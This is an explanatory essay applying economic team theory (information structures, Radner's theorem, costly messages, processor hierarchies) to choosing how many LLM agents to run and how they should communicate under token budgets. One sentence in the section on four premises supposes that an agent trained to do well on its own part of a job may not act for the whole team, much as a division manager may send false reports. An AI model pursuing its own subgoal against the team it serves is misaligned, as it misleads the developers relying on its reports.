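# How many LLM agents should interact? Team theory, costly communication and token budgets

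## What team theory studies and what a team of LLM agents is

A developer using large language models for a task usually has a fixed number of tokens to work with. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The developer can use them all on one model working alone, or can run several copies, give each some of the material and let them write to one another. Each message uses tokens when one copy writes it and again whenever another copy reads it. The developer therefore has to decide how many copies to run and which of them should communicate with each other.

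Economists were working on a closely related problem decades before language models existed. Team theory studies who should tell what to whom when people share one goal but have different information and communication is costly.

### Where the theory came from

In 1943, Jacob Marschak became director of the Cowles Commission, a home for young mathematical economists at the University of Chicago (Takami, 2019, *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation*). His paper *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) described an attempt, encouraged by the US Office of Naval Research, to treat organisations scientifically. It drew on the economic theory of the firm and on newer theories of statistical decisions, games and communication. The whole task was too big to tackle at once, so Marschak started with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team".

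In the same year, the discussion paper *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) set out the mathematics. The published version appeared in 1962 under Roy Radner's name alone and is the usual reference for his theorem on optimal decision rules. Radner and Marschak's book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, followed in 1972.

By then economists were turning to noncooperative games, in which each player pursues its own payoff, and team theory was somewhat neglected, as Garicano and Prat (2011) recount in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, helps explain why. He considered a firm whose head makes decisions for all the divisions based on reports from their managers. A manager who cares about his own division's profit may do better by sending a false report, a problem team theory excludes by assuming that everyone in the firm shares the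 same goal. Groves found pay rules that would make such a manager behave as if he belonged to a team, and a large literature on contracts and mechanisms grew up around problems of this kind. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, writes that team theory is mostly about how best to communicate when communication is costly, while incentive theory gets much of its interest from supposing that people want different things.

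The typical contract model, though, fixes who does which job and who sees which information, and leaves only the contract to be chosen. Garicano and Prat object that firms choose those things too, and that the choice matters even when everybody is loyal, because talking, reading and thinking take time. Economists returned to team theory to study such questions. Jacques Crémer used it to ask how a firm should group its units into divisions, and Prat to ask whether a team should consist of people who see the world alike. From the 1990s, others directly modelled the cost of handling information, for instance in hierarchies of processors.

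Engineers had also taken up the theory. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* applied it to control systems, and *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), which grew out of a 2002 conference paper, applied it to teamwork among software agents. The theory suits machines well. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) asked readers to imagine a systems engineer with a set of computers and some communication channels of limited capacity. The engineer has to program the computers and code the messages so that the whole system produces as much as possible. Each "manager" in their model was one of those computers. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, similarly compares selfless team members to "well-programmed robots". A developer building a team of language models is in roughly the same position as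 Groves and Radner's engineer. In *TeamGym*, a test and training environment for groups of language models, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) state their set-up as a team problem in Marschak and Radner's sense.

### What a team is, in symbols

Suppose two partners run a small restaurant and share its profit. One is at the fish market and can see whether the fish is good. The other is in the kitchen with the bookings and can see whether the room will be full. The buyer has to decide whether to buy fish, and the cook has to write the menu before the buyer gets back. If the buyer buys good fish, the room is full and fish is on the menu, they make £120. If the buyer buys fish in any other case, they lose £40. If fish is on the menu but the buyer hasn't bought any, annoyed guests cost them £20. If there is no fish bought and none on the menu, they gain and lose nothing.

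The theory describes such a situation with five objects.

- The state of the world, *x*, is everything uncertain that matters to the result. Here it is the quality of the fish together with the number of bookings. Each possible state has a known probability; say that good and poor fish are equally likely, that full and quiet rooms are too, and that the two have nothing to do with each other.
- A signal, *s*ᵢ, is what member *i* observes about the state. The buyer's signal is the fish and the cook's is the bookings.
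- The information structure, η = (η₁, …, ηₙ), is the account of who knows what when they act, after any messages. Member *i* then knows *y*ᵢ = ηᵢ(*x*), which is its own signal plus whatever others have told it.
- A decision rule, δᵢ, is member *i*'s plan of what to do for each thing it might know, so that its action is *a*ᵢ = δᵢ(*y*ᵢ). "Buy if the fish is good" is a decision rule.
- The team payoff, ω(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), depends on the state and on everybody's actions. There is one such function for the whole team.

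That last item makes the group a team. Garicano and Prat point out that, in modern terms, a team is a game of incomplete information in which all players have the same payoff function.

For a given information structure, the designer looks for the decision rules with the highest expected payoff:

Ω(η) = max over δ of E[ ω(*x*, δ₁(η₁(*x*)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(*x*))) ]

If the partners send no messages, their best plan is for the buyer to buy whenever the fish is good and for the cook to list it whenever the room is full. On a quarter of days they earn £120, on a quarter they waste £40 of fish, on a quarter they annoy guests at a cost of £20, and on the rest nothing happens. They average £15 a day.

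The partners have to choose the two rules together. If the cook never lists fish and the buyer never buys any, they earn nothing, yet neither can do better by changing only their own rule. A pair of rules that neither partner can improve on alone is called person-by-person optimal. Radner's theorem gives conditions under which person-by-person optimal rules are also the best rules for the team.

### Comparing information structures

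Now suppose the partners can text each other. If only the cook reports the bookings, the buyer stops buying for quiet days, and the average rises to £25. If only the buyer reports on the fish, the cook stops listing fish that won't arrive, and the average is £20. If both report, they make no mistakes and average £30.

Whether a message is worth sending depends on what it costs. The theory's central comparison is between net values. The net value of an information structure is Ω(η) − *c*(η), its best expected payoff less its cost, and one structure is better than another if this figure is higher. In the restaurant, with a cost of either £3 or £7 for the trouble of each message, the figures are these:

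| Information structure | Best expected payoff | Net value at £3 a message | Net value at £7 a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | £15 | £15 | £15 |
| Cook tells buyer | £25 | £22 | £18 |
| Buyer tells cook | £20 | £17 | £13 |
| Each tells the other | £30 | £24 | £16 |

If a message costs £3, the partners should tell each other everything. At £7 only the cook should write, and above £10 neither should. Both messages answer a yes-or-no question, but the cook's is worth twice as much as the buyer's because wasted fish costs more than annoyed guests.

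The answer depended on the £3 and the £7, which are invented. Garicano and Prat regard this as the main weakness of team theory. It can compare the benefits of an enormous range of information structures, including rules such as "work alone unless somebody sees something abnormal, then call a meeting", but it "says nothing about their cost or feasibility", which have to come from outside the model. Without further assumptions drawn from watching real organisations, a great many structures remain possible answers. Groves and Radner acknowledged this limit in their own paper, which compared expected output under four information structures and left the technology for processing the information to later research.

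Recent work on language models has the same gap. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that creates a new communication pattern for each query. In training, the method minimises a loss of the form *L*(utility) + λ*L*(cost), which is close to net value with the sign reversed. The number λ is an input, like the £7, and sets how much task performance the designer will give up for less communication.

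### Agents, coordinators and networks

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can work with at once. If the model needs information about a task that it didn't learn in training, that information has to be in the window.

An LLM agent is a model run in a loop. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that observes, reasons, acts and then observes again, usually with instructions about its role, some tools and a memory. The agent might search a folder of contracts, read the results and then search again. Several agents can use the same underlying model and still differ, because their instructions and the contents of their context windows differ.

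Many teams have a coordinator, an agent that assigns work to others, questions them or combines their answers. *InconLens* (2026) describes the common centralised design, in which the coordinator breaks the user's request into smaller goals, assigns them to worker agents, follows their progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop. Other teams have no coordinator. In some of the arrangements that Park and colleagues test, the agents speak in a fixed order or choose the next speaker themselves, and a separate agent reads the transcript and makes the decision.

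The communication network specifies which agents receive messages from which others. *MOC* (2026) uses the usual representation, a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another means that information flows in that direction. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows, so 3 agents have 6 and 10 agents have 90. A sparse network uses few of them. Adding agents also adds to token use. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) counts the role descriptions, synchronising messages and settling of conflicts that come with each added agent as coordination tokens, and compares them to the overhead of a firm that has expanded too far.

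Who knows what in a team depends on the order of messages as well as on who is linked to whom. In Groves and Radner's model, a central manager exchanges messages with several enterprises and sends its own message before receiving any. If the enterprises had gone first, over the same links, the manager could have passed on what each had told it, and in Groves and Radner's example the result would have been as good as complete communication.

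### Matching the terms

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, describe a planning system in terms that line up closely with the theory's. All the agents share a common context, such as a list of appointments and the regular capacity to serve them. Each specialist can also read a local record that the coordinator has not seen, for instance the outside providers available for one appointment. The specialist turns its record into a report, the coordinator turns the reports into a plan, and the team's loss is one if the plan is wrong and zero if it is right. Adding the more general terms of Park and colleagues gives this correspondence:

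| Team theory | In the restaurant | In a team of LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The fish and the bookings | The facts that decide the right answer, such as the contents of contracts, records or code |
| Signal | What each partner sees at six | The common context and the material given to one agent |
| Message | A text from one partner to the other | Text that one agent writes and another reads |
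| Information structure | Who knows about the fish and the bookings when deciding | What each agent has in its context window when it acts |
| Decision rule | "Buy if the fish is good" | The model together with its instructions |
| Team payoff | The day's profit | The score of the final answer |
| Cost of the structure | The trouble of texting | Tokens written and read |

Team theory fits LLM agents least closely on decision rules. Marschak and Radner's designer picks the best possible rule, whereas a developer picks a model and writes instructions, and the model's training determines the rest. Park and colleagues therefore define an agent's policy as a probability distribution over what it might ask, report or decide, given the information it has. Communication costs don't carry over exactly either. In Ao and colleagues' model, a report that can take *b* different values needs about log₂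 *b* bits, so a yes-or-no answer needs one bit. An agent that gives that answer in a paragraph uses far more than one bit's worth of tokens, and the paper notes that in practice the cost depends on the message's actual length.

### Four premises

To apply the theory's results to a team of LLM agents, a developer has to assume four things about the team.

1. Messages have a known price. Tokens are easy to count, so a developer seems better placed here than the restaurant partners. But a short message can leave its reader with more to work out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that delivering fewer tokens can require more inference, meaning more computation by the model that receives them, so the length of a message may understate or overstate its price.

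2. Members hold different evidence. A message is informative, Groves and Radner observe, only if it tells the receiver something new. When every agent starts from the same documents, no message can add a fact about the state, and any gain from having several agents must come from somewhere else. Ao and colleagues make a related distinction between a critic that rechecks a schedule using the reports already in hand and a specialist that opens another record. Both can improve the plan, but only the specialist adds evidence.

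3. Members use their information well. Ω(η) is a maximum, the payoff under the best possible decision rules. It follows, as Garicano and Prat note, that better information for one member can never lower it, since that member could always act as before. A language model offers no such guarantee. Ao and colleagues split a planner's risk of failure into the lowest risk that its information allows and an excess that comes from how it uses that information, and the classical theory sets the excess to zero. Park and colleagues add that an agent may fail to find the relevant fact in a long document it already holds, in which case it has nothing useful to report.

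4. Members share one goal. Copies of one model, run by one developer on one task, look like the computers in Groves and Radner's picture. Agents that negotiate for different owners look more like Groves's division managers, who may gain by sending a false report. Even inside a single firm's system, an agent that its developers trained to do well on its own part of the job may not do what is best for the whole.

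## What a message is worth to a team

In the restaurant, the cook's message raised the partners' best average result by £10 a day and the buyer's raised it by £5. A message's worth is the best payoff the team can reach with the message minus the best it can reach without it. When two partners each see one of two things and choose one of two actions, the designer can find both payoffs by trying every rule. For much larger problems, the designer needs a way to recognise the best rules without trying them all, and Radner's theorem provides one for an important class of teams.

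### When no member can do better alone

The best rules for a team are always person-by-person optimal, because if one member could raise the shared payoff by changing its own rule, the team's rules wouldn't be the best. Garicano and Prat point out that this isn't true of ordinary games, where one player may have a reason to depart from an outcome that is good for the players jointly.

The reverse doesn't hold. The partners who never buy fish and never list it are person-by-person optimal at £0 a day, although £15 is available. A developer can get stuck in the same way by adjusting one agent's instructions at a time, keeping each change that raises the team's score, and stopping when no single change helps. Changing two agents' instructions together might still do much better.

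Radner's theorem gives conditions under which a team's decision rules are the best possible if no member can improve them by slightly changing its own rule. Ui (2008) restates these conditions in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*. The team's payoff must be differentiable in the members' actions, meaning that it has no kinks or jumps. It must also be concave, meaning that actions halfway between any two sets of actions give at least the average of the two payoffs. Finally, the expected payoff must have an upper limit and stay finite when members alter their rules slightly.

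To see why, imagine the payoff as a hill, where one member moves the team east or west and the other moves it north or south. On a smooth hill, the slope in a diagonal direction is a combination of the slopes in those two directions. So if neither member can climb higher alone, the ground is flat in every direction, which on a concave hill means the team is at the summit.

Both main conditions matter. Suppose two people lift a table and their payoff is the height of its lower end. This payoff is concave but has a kink wherever the two ends are level. With both ends on the floor, neither person gains anything by lifting alone. In the restaurant example, the partners can only say yes or no, so there is no slope to follow.

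### Two shops and one oven

A bakery has two shops and one oven. Each shop has a manager, and the managers share the profit. Every morning, each decides how much more or less than usual to bake. Write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for those differences, so that −1 means one batch fewer than usual, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ for how far demand at each shop is above or below normal. Compared with a usual day, the payoff is

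2(*m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q* *a*₁*a*₂

The first part rewards a manager for baking more when demand is high and less when it is low. The squares penalise big departures from routine. The last part reflects use of the oven, which is good when one manager bakes more and the other bakes less. If both bake more, they get in each other's way, and if both bake less, the oven stands idle. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two decisions interact. Each manager sees demand at only one shop. Demand at each shop has mean 0 and variance *s*².

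To find manager 1's best action, differentiate the payoff with respect to *a*₁ and set the expected result to zero, given what manager 1 knows:

*a*₁ = *m*₁ − *q* × (manager 1's expectation of *a*₂)

So manager 1 starts from local demand and bakes less the more the other shop is likely to bake. Manager 2's condition is the same with the numbers swapped. The payoff is concave when *q* is below 1, so rules that satisfy both conditions are the best the team can have.

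At *q* = 2 the theorem would no longer apply. On a day of normal demand, neither manager acting alone could gain by departing from routine. But if one baked *t* batches more and the other *t* batches fewer, the payoff would be 2*t*², which grows without limit as *t* increases.

There is a shortcut for calculating the best expected payoff. If we multiply each manager's condition by that manager's own action, average, and add the two results, we find that under the best rules the average of *m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂ equals the average of everything the payoff formula subtracts. Since the formula counts *m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂ twice, the best expected payoff is E[*m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂].

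### Why the best rules are straight lines

The example has a quadratic payoff. If the signals are also jointly normal (Gaussian), the best rules are linear, meaning each manager multiplies what they know by fixed numbers.

With normal variables, the best estimate of one from another is a linear function. If manager 2 uses a linear rule, manager 1's best estimate of *a*₂ is linear in *m*₁, and so manager 1's best reply is linear too. A pair of linear rules can therefore satisfy both conditions, and by Radner's theorem that pair is the team's optimum. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, by the control engineers Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu, proves the result by substituting a linear rule with unknown coefficients into the conditions and showing that exactly one set of coefficients works.

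This saves the designer from searching through every function of the signal that could serve as a rule. In the bakery with no messages, the designer has only one number left to find.

### The price a message can bear

In the first case, the signals are independent, so demand at one shop gives no clue to demand at the other. Without messages, each manager expects the other to bake the usual amount on average, so they choose *a*₁ = *m*₁ and *a*₂ = *m*₂. The payoff is 2*s*².

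Now manager 1 tells manager 2 what *m*₁ is.

1. Manager 2 can work out *a*₁ exactly, and chooses *a*₂ = *m*₂ − *q* *a*₁.
2. Manager 1 knows this and expects *a*₂ to be −*q* *a*₁ on average. The condition for *a*₁ becomes *a*₁ = *m*₁ + *q*²*a*₁, so *a*₁ = *m*₁/(1 − *q*²).
3. The payoff is *s*²/(1 − *q*²) + *s*².

Subtracting the 2*s*² that they had before gives the value of the message:

*s*²*q*²/(1 − *q*²)

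At *q* = 0.5 that is a third of *s*². If manager 1 had kept baking *m*₁ and only manager 2 had adjusted, the message would have been worth *s*²*q*², or a quarter of *s*². The rest of the gain comes from manager 1, the sender, who responds more strongly to local demand knowing that manager 2 will adjust.

A message in the other direction is worth the same again, so a full exchange is worth twice as much.

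Demand at the two shops may well move together, for example because it is raining on both. Let the correlation be *r*, and let the signals be jointly normal. Without messages, manager 1's best estimate of *m*₂ is *r* *m*₁. The best rule is *a*₁ = *m*₁/(1 + *qr*), likewise for manager 2, and the payoff is 2*s*²/(1 + *qr*). If they tell each other everything, solving the two conditions together gives *a*₁ = (*m*₁ − *q* *m*₂)/(1 − *q*²), and the payoff is 2*s*²(1 − *qr*)/(1 − *q*²). The difference is the value of a full exchange:

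2*s*²*q*²(1 − *r*²) / [(1 − *q*²)(1 + *qr*)]

Here are some values, as multiples of *s*²:

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 (no interaction) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| *q* = 0.9 | 8.53 | 4.41 | 0.90 |

Messages are useful when the members' actions interact and their signals differ. If the shops had separate ovens, each manager would do best by looking only at local demand, however uncertain the other shop's demand was. If the shops always had the same demand, each manager would already know what the other could report. A message's value also rises with *s*², since a report is of little use when demand hardly varies.

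Correlation makes a message's value depend on whether it is sent first or second. At *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9, a single message from manager 1 is worth 0.024*s*², and the reply adds another 0.063*s*². Manager 1 still has to guess what manager 2 will do until the reply arrives, after which neither has to guess. A designer who tested the first message alone might reject it, even though the two together would be worth sending.

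Messages are also commonly used to improve estimates, which the bakery example leaves out because each manager sees local demand perfectly. Suppose instead that both shops face the same demand, with variance 1, and that each manager has a reading of it with an independent error, also of variance 1. Even with separate ovens, sharing the readings raises the payoff from 1 to 1.33, because two readings together are more accurate than one. A second opinion can therefore be worth getting even when nobody needs to coordinate, provided its errors differ from those of the first.

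The same algebra extends to larger teams, where the designer also has to choose which pairs of members should be in contact.

### Better information and the best payoff

No value in the table is negative, because better information can't lower a team's best payoff. Each member can still follow every rule it could follow before.

By the statistician David Blackwell's definition, one source of information is "better" than another if someone who has the first could imitate the second by leaving things out or adding random errors. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. In the restaurant, for example, swapping the costs of wasted fish and annoyed guests would make the buyer's message worth more than the cook's. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, argued that the right general question is when one information structure is better than another for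 every possible payoff, and expected most single-person results on this question to be hard to extend to teams.

The guarantee covers the best achievable payoff, which the team may not reach. Take the bakery with independent demand and *q* = 0.5, and suppose manager 2 misunderstands the message. Manager 2 treats the other shop's demand as information about local demand and bakes for the average of the two, while manager 1 bakes as before. The payoff falls from 2*s*² to *s*². The team would have been better off without the message, even though it was accurate and free. Teams of LLM agents can lose in the same way when they handle messages badly.

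### Speaking only when there is something to say

So far each manager has either always reported or never reported. But on most days demand is close to normal and there isn't much to report. Under management by exception, which Marschak and Radner analysed in chapter 6 of their book, managers work alone until one of them sees something abnormal. In the version Garicano and Prat describe, an emergency triggers a meeting where everybody learns everything. The meeting has a fixed cost, and the designer chooses which signals count as emergencies.

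A single message is the simplest case. Let demand be independent at the two shops, and let manager 1 decide each morning whether to pay *c* to report *m*₁. If manager 1 reports, the expected payoff for that value of *m*₁ is *m*₁²/(1 − *q*²) + *s*². If manager 1 stays silent, it is *m*₁² + *s*². The report is therefore worth *m*₁²*q*²/(1 − *q*²), and manager 1 should make it only if this is more than *c*, which means only if

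|*m*₁| > √(*c*(1 − *q*²)) / *q*

Because the value depends on the square of *m*₁, news of demand 2 above normal is worth four times as much as news of demand 1 above normal. With *q* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *c* = 1/3, the threshold is exactly 1. If demand follows a normal distribution, the choices compare as follows:

| Manager 1's practice | Share of days with a message | Average value | Average cost | Net |
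|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never report | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always report | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Report only if demand is more than 1 from normal | 32% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Reporting every day is no better than never reporting. Reporting on about a third of days keeps 80% of the value of daily reporting and gives the team a net gain of 0.16. If manager 2 does the same, the net gain doubles to 0.32.

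Marschak and Radner's meeting is less selective than single messages because the managers always exchange both figures. Suppose they can't send single messages, and a meeting costs as much as two messages, or 2/3. If they use the same threshold, each should call a meeting when local demand differs from normal by more than about 1.25. The net gain is then about 0.24. It is lower than 0.32 because when one manager's demand is unusual, the team also bears the cost of sharing the other's figure, even if that figure is close to normal.

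When no report arrives, manager 2 still learns that demand at the other shop is within 1 of normal. That demand is as likely to be slightly high as slightly low, so manager 2 has no reason to do anything differently. If manager 1 instead reported only demand more than 1 above normal, silence would mean that demand at the other shop was 0.29 below normal on average, and manager 2 should bake about 0.19 more than local demand alone would justify.

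A developer could similarly instruct an agent to report a finding only if it would change what another agent should do. This instruction is harder for the agent to follow than for the baker. Manager 1 can read the threshold off a formula, but an agent has to judge how much its finding matters to work it may not have seen, which uses tokens. The receiving agent also has to know that silence means the sender found nothing unusual, not that it failed to look.

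### When the best rules are hard to find

The bakery has a simple solution because its payoff is quadratic and its signals are normal, but most teams have neither. Lall notes in *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that finding a team's best rules is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

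The difficulty arises because the right action for one member depends on what the other would do after every signal it might have seen, so the team can't take its signals one at a time. Suppose two members each see one of 10 signals and choose between 2 actions. Each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, so together they have just over a million pairs of rules. One person who saw both signals and chose both actions could take the 100 combinations of signals one at a time and pick the best of 4 pairs of actions for each, which makes 400 options to check. With 20 signals each, the two members have more than a trillion pairs of rules, while the single decision maker has 1,600 options to check.

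Varaiya concluded from the early results that working out the best rules takes considerably more computing for a team than for a single decision maker, so a designer would use a team only where physical or institutional constraints forced it. For LLM agents, such a constraint might be a context window too small for all the material, or records that only one agent has permission to open. Where neither applies, giving one agent all the material avoids the problem of working out rules for a team.

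People do not find the best design by judgement either. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* describes an exercise in which sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Few of them did any calculations, and 10% recommended the best design according to team theory. The others relied on rules of thumb, and their recommendations were inefficient and sometimes contradicted one another.

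### When one member's action changes what another sees

In the bakery, what manager 2 sees depends only on demand and on what manager 1 reports. Engineers call a team static if every member's information depends only on the outside world, and dynamic if one member's action affects what another observes. For example, if manager 2 couldn't see demand at the other shop but could see how full the oven was, manager 1 would be sending information just by baking.

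Dynamic teams are harder because the payoff is not always concave in the rules, even when it is concave in the actions. Changing manager 1's rule changes what manager 2 learns from a full oven, and so what manager 2 should do.

Ho and Chu found a large class of dynamic teams that stay manageable. They call an information structure partially nested if, whenever one member's action affects what another sees, the second member knows everything the first one knew. The second member can then work out what the first did, because the team agreed its rules in advance. It can subtract the effect of that action from what it sees, leaving only information about the outside world. This reduces the problem to a static one, and with a quadratic payoff and normally distributed signals, the best rules are linear.

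A chain of command fits this pattern if everyone knows what the people above them knew, and Ho and Chu note that it needs no sideways communication. Two linked control systems also fit if each receives the other's observations one step late, because an action by one also takes one step to affect the other.

Ho and Chu add that the reduction works only if members follow fixed rules with no randomness. If a member chooses at random, others can't work out what it did just from knowing what it knew. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two runs from the same context can produce different work. An agent that follows another would need a record of what the first agent did as well as the material it started from.

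Hans Witsenhausen had shown in 1968 what can happen outside this class. Gattami, in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling*, sets out his example. The state is a number *x*, which member 1 sees exactly. Member 1 can shift it by an amount *u*₀, at a cost of *k*₀*u*₀². Member 2 sees the shifted number blurred by random noise *w*, and has to guess it with a number *u*₁. The team wants to minimise

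E[ *k*₀*u*₀² + (*x* + *u*₀ − *u*₁)² ]

Member 1 knows what member 2 needs to know but can't send a message. It can help only by shifting the number to a value that member 2 can easily recognise, so linear rules may not be best even though both *x* and *w* are normal and the cost is quadratic.

Suppose *x* has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and *k*₀ = 0.04. The best pair of linear rules gives an average cost of 0.96. If member 1 instead moves every positive *x* to +5 and every negative *x* to −5, the two points are ten standard deviations of noise apart, so member 2 almost always guesses the right one. The average cost drops to 0.40, almost all of it from the shifting.

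Member 1 has turned its action into a code. Gattami shows that if the size of *u*₀ is limited rather than given a cost, and member 2 reads *u*₀ and tries to recover *x*, the problem becomes the standard one of sending a number down a noisy channel. Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists and that it isn't linear. Nearly fifty years later, *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the problem and reported that the explicit form of these rules was still unknown. The difficulty depends on averaging over the noise. Gattami proves that linear rules are optimal again if the team guards against the worst case, with the cost measured relative to the size of the disturbance.

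LLM agents that work on the same files are in a similar position. Suppose one agent is fixing a program that reads delivery dates and discovers that a supplier writes the day before the month. The smallest fix is to swap two numbers in one line. The agent could also rename the variables and add a test with an unambiguous date. The larger edit uses more tokens and makes the program no more correct today, but the next agent to open the file will see that the day comes first. As with moving *x* to +5, the agent does more than the task needs so that another agent can read the result.

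Unlike Witsenhausen's team, the agents can leave a note. If member 1 could tell member 2 the value of *x*, member 1 wouldn't need to shift anything, member 2 would guess perfectly, and the cost would fall to zero. A direct message is therefore worth 0.40 compared with the two-point code, and the team should prefer the code only if a message costs more than that. In a shared folder, a one-line comment will often take less work than rearranging a file.

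Either way, the reader has to know how to interpret what it finds. Member 2 can read +5 as "*x* was positive" only because it knows member 1's rule. Well-designed team members would have agreed on the rule beforehand. For LLM agents, the developer has to write it into the instructions or rely on behavior the models learned in training.

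## Which structures are best when processing and attention are limited

The bakery model assumed that a message cost *c* without explaining why. To explain the cost, economists had to specify what handling information uses up. Some chose the time it takes to read, some the knowledge needed to solve a problem, and others the attention colleagues pay to one another. The best structure depends on which of these is scarce, and that differs between LLM agents and managers.

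### Adding up forty numbers

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modeled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a network of managers by how many processors it used and how long it took to act on information after receiving it.

Suppose a firm has to add up the orders from 40 branches. In one unit of time, a processor can read one number and add it to a running total. It can send its total to another processor instantly, but the receiver needs a unit of time to read it. Cukrowski (1995) explains in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm* that the processors make no mistakes and the data and channels are free, so processors are the only scarce resource.

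One processor takes 40 units of time. Eight processors can do it as follows:

1. Each reads 5 numbers, which takes 5 units and leaves 8 subtotals.
2. Four processors send their subtotals to the other four, which add them in. This takes 1 unit and leaves 4 subtotals.
3. Two of those four send theirs to the other two, which takes 1 more unit.
4. One of the last two sends its subtotal to the other, which has the answer after 8 units.

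With *N* numbers and *P* processors, where *P* is a power of 2 that divides *N* exactly, the minimum delay is

*D* = *N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

The first term is the time spent reading the original numbers, which falls as processors are added. The second is the time spent combining subtotals, which rises. For 40 numbers and 8 processors, the total time is 5 + 3 = 8.

If the *N* numbers don't divide evenly among the *P* processors, *R* numbers are left over after each processor has read an equal share. The processors then combine these leftovers with their *P* subtotals, roughly halving the number of items in each unit of time. The delay is *N*/*P* rounded down, plus log₂(*P* + *R*) rounded up. For example, 12 processors given 40 numbers read 3 each and leave 4 over. Combining the resulting 16 items takes 4 units, so the total delay is 7.

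| Processors | Delay | Numbers and subtotals read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 21 | 41 |
| 4 | 12 | 43 |
| 8 | 8 | 47 |
| 12 | 7 | 51 |
| 40 | 7 | 79 |

Adding a second processor saves 19 units of time. Going from 8 processors to 12 saves one unit, and adding 28 more saves none. The last column rises because a processor has to read each message. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, concludes that, in general, working in parallel reduces delay but uses more computing in total. A developer who pays for tokens pays for the total in the last column. Compared with one processor, a team of 8 gets the answer five times as fast for about 18% more reading.

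In the eight-processor network, the processor that ends up with the answer reads five original numbers, like every other processor, and then receives reports from three others. One of those three has two subordinates, another has one, and the third has none. Radner called this skip-level reporting. Cukrowski (1995) notes in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* that Radner knew of it at AT&T but didn't think it was widespread.

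### Coordinators, queues and mistakes

Suppose a coordinator reads every worker's report but none of the original items. Under Radner's assumptions, eight workers and 40 items give a delay of 13 units, because the workers read for 5 units and the coordinator then reads the eight reports one at a time. With twenty workers the delay would be 22 units, because the workers' reading time would fall by 3 units while the coordinator's would rise by 12.

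Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, asked what happens if processors make mistakes. Their processors look for the best of *N* projects by comparing them two at a time, and each comparison has some chance of discarding the better one. If that chance is 10%, their method gives these results for 40 projects:

| Arrangement | Processors | Delay | Chance of choosing the best project |
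|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 40 | 22% |
| Coordinator with eight workers | 9 | 13 | 49% |
| Balanced tree, two subordinates each | 15 | 11 | 55% |
| Radner's tree | 8 | 8 | 55% |

A lone processor does badly because the best project, if it comes up early, has to win dozens of comparisons. In Radner's tree, it has to win at most seven. Schulte and Grüner found that Radner's tree beats the other two hierarchies on quality as well as speed, so a firm doesn't have to trade one for the other.

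Cukrowski reached the opposite conclusion about quality for a team whose members misunderstand what the firm wants. In his example with eight projects, a regular pyramid of seven people takes 6 units of time and a skip-level tree of four people takes 4 units, but the skip-level tree's expected error is about 18% larger. The calculation is doubtful because it treats the chosen project as an average of all eight, weighted by their chances of being chosen, whereas a real team chooses one project.

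All of this depends on the operation being associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't matter, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*). Adding is associative, and so is finding the lowest of 40 prices, but a lot of work with text is not associative. Suppose two of 40 witness statements contradict each other about the time of a phone call. If different agents summarise those two, each may leave out the time as a minor detail, and then no agent further up can find the contradiction.

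LLM agents also read much faster than they write, instead of reading one item per unit of time. A coordinator can take in eight short reports almost as quickly as one, so most of the queue at the top disappears. The size of its context window is a tighter limit than its reading speed. Radner's processors have unlimited room for incoming data, but a coordinator whose reports overflow its context window has to drop some, shorten them or pass them to another agent. A developer may therefore need several layers of agents even if speed doesn't matter.

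### When the work keeps coming

Radner's tree suits a single batch of data. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) asked what a firm should do if new batches arrive all the time, so that it cares about how many it can finish. Garicano and Prat illustrate the difference with a batch of four numbers:

| Arrangement | Delay | Total work | Time between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor reads all four | 4 | 4 | 4 |
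| Two read two each, then one adds the other's subtotal | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two read two each, a third only adds subtotals | 4 | 6 | 2 |

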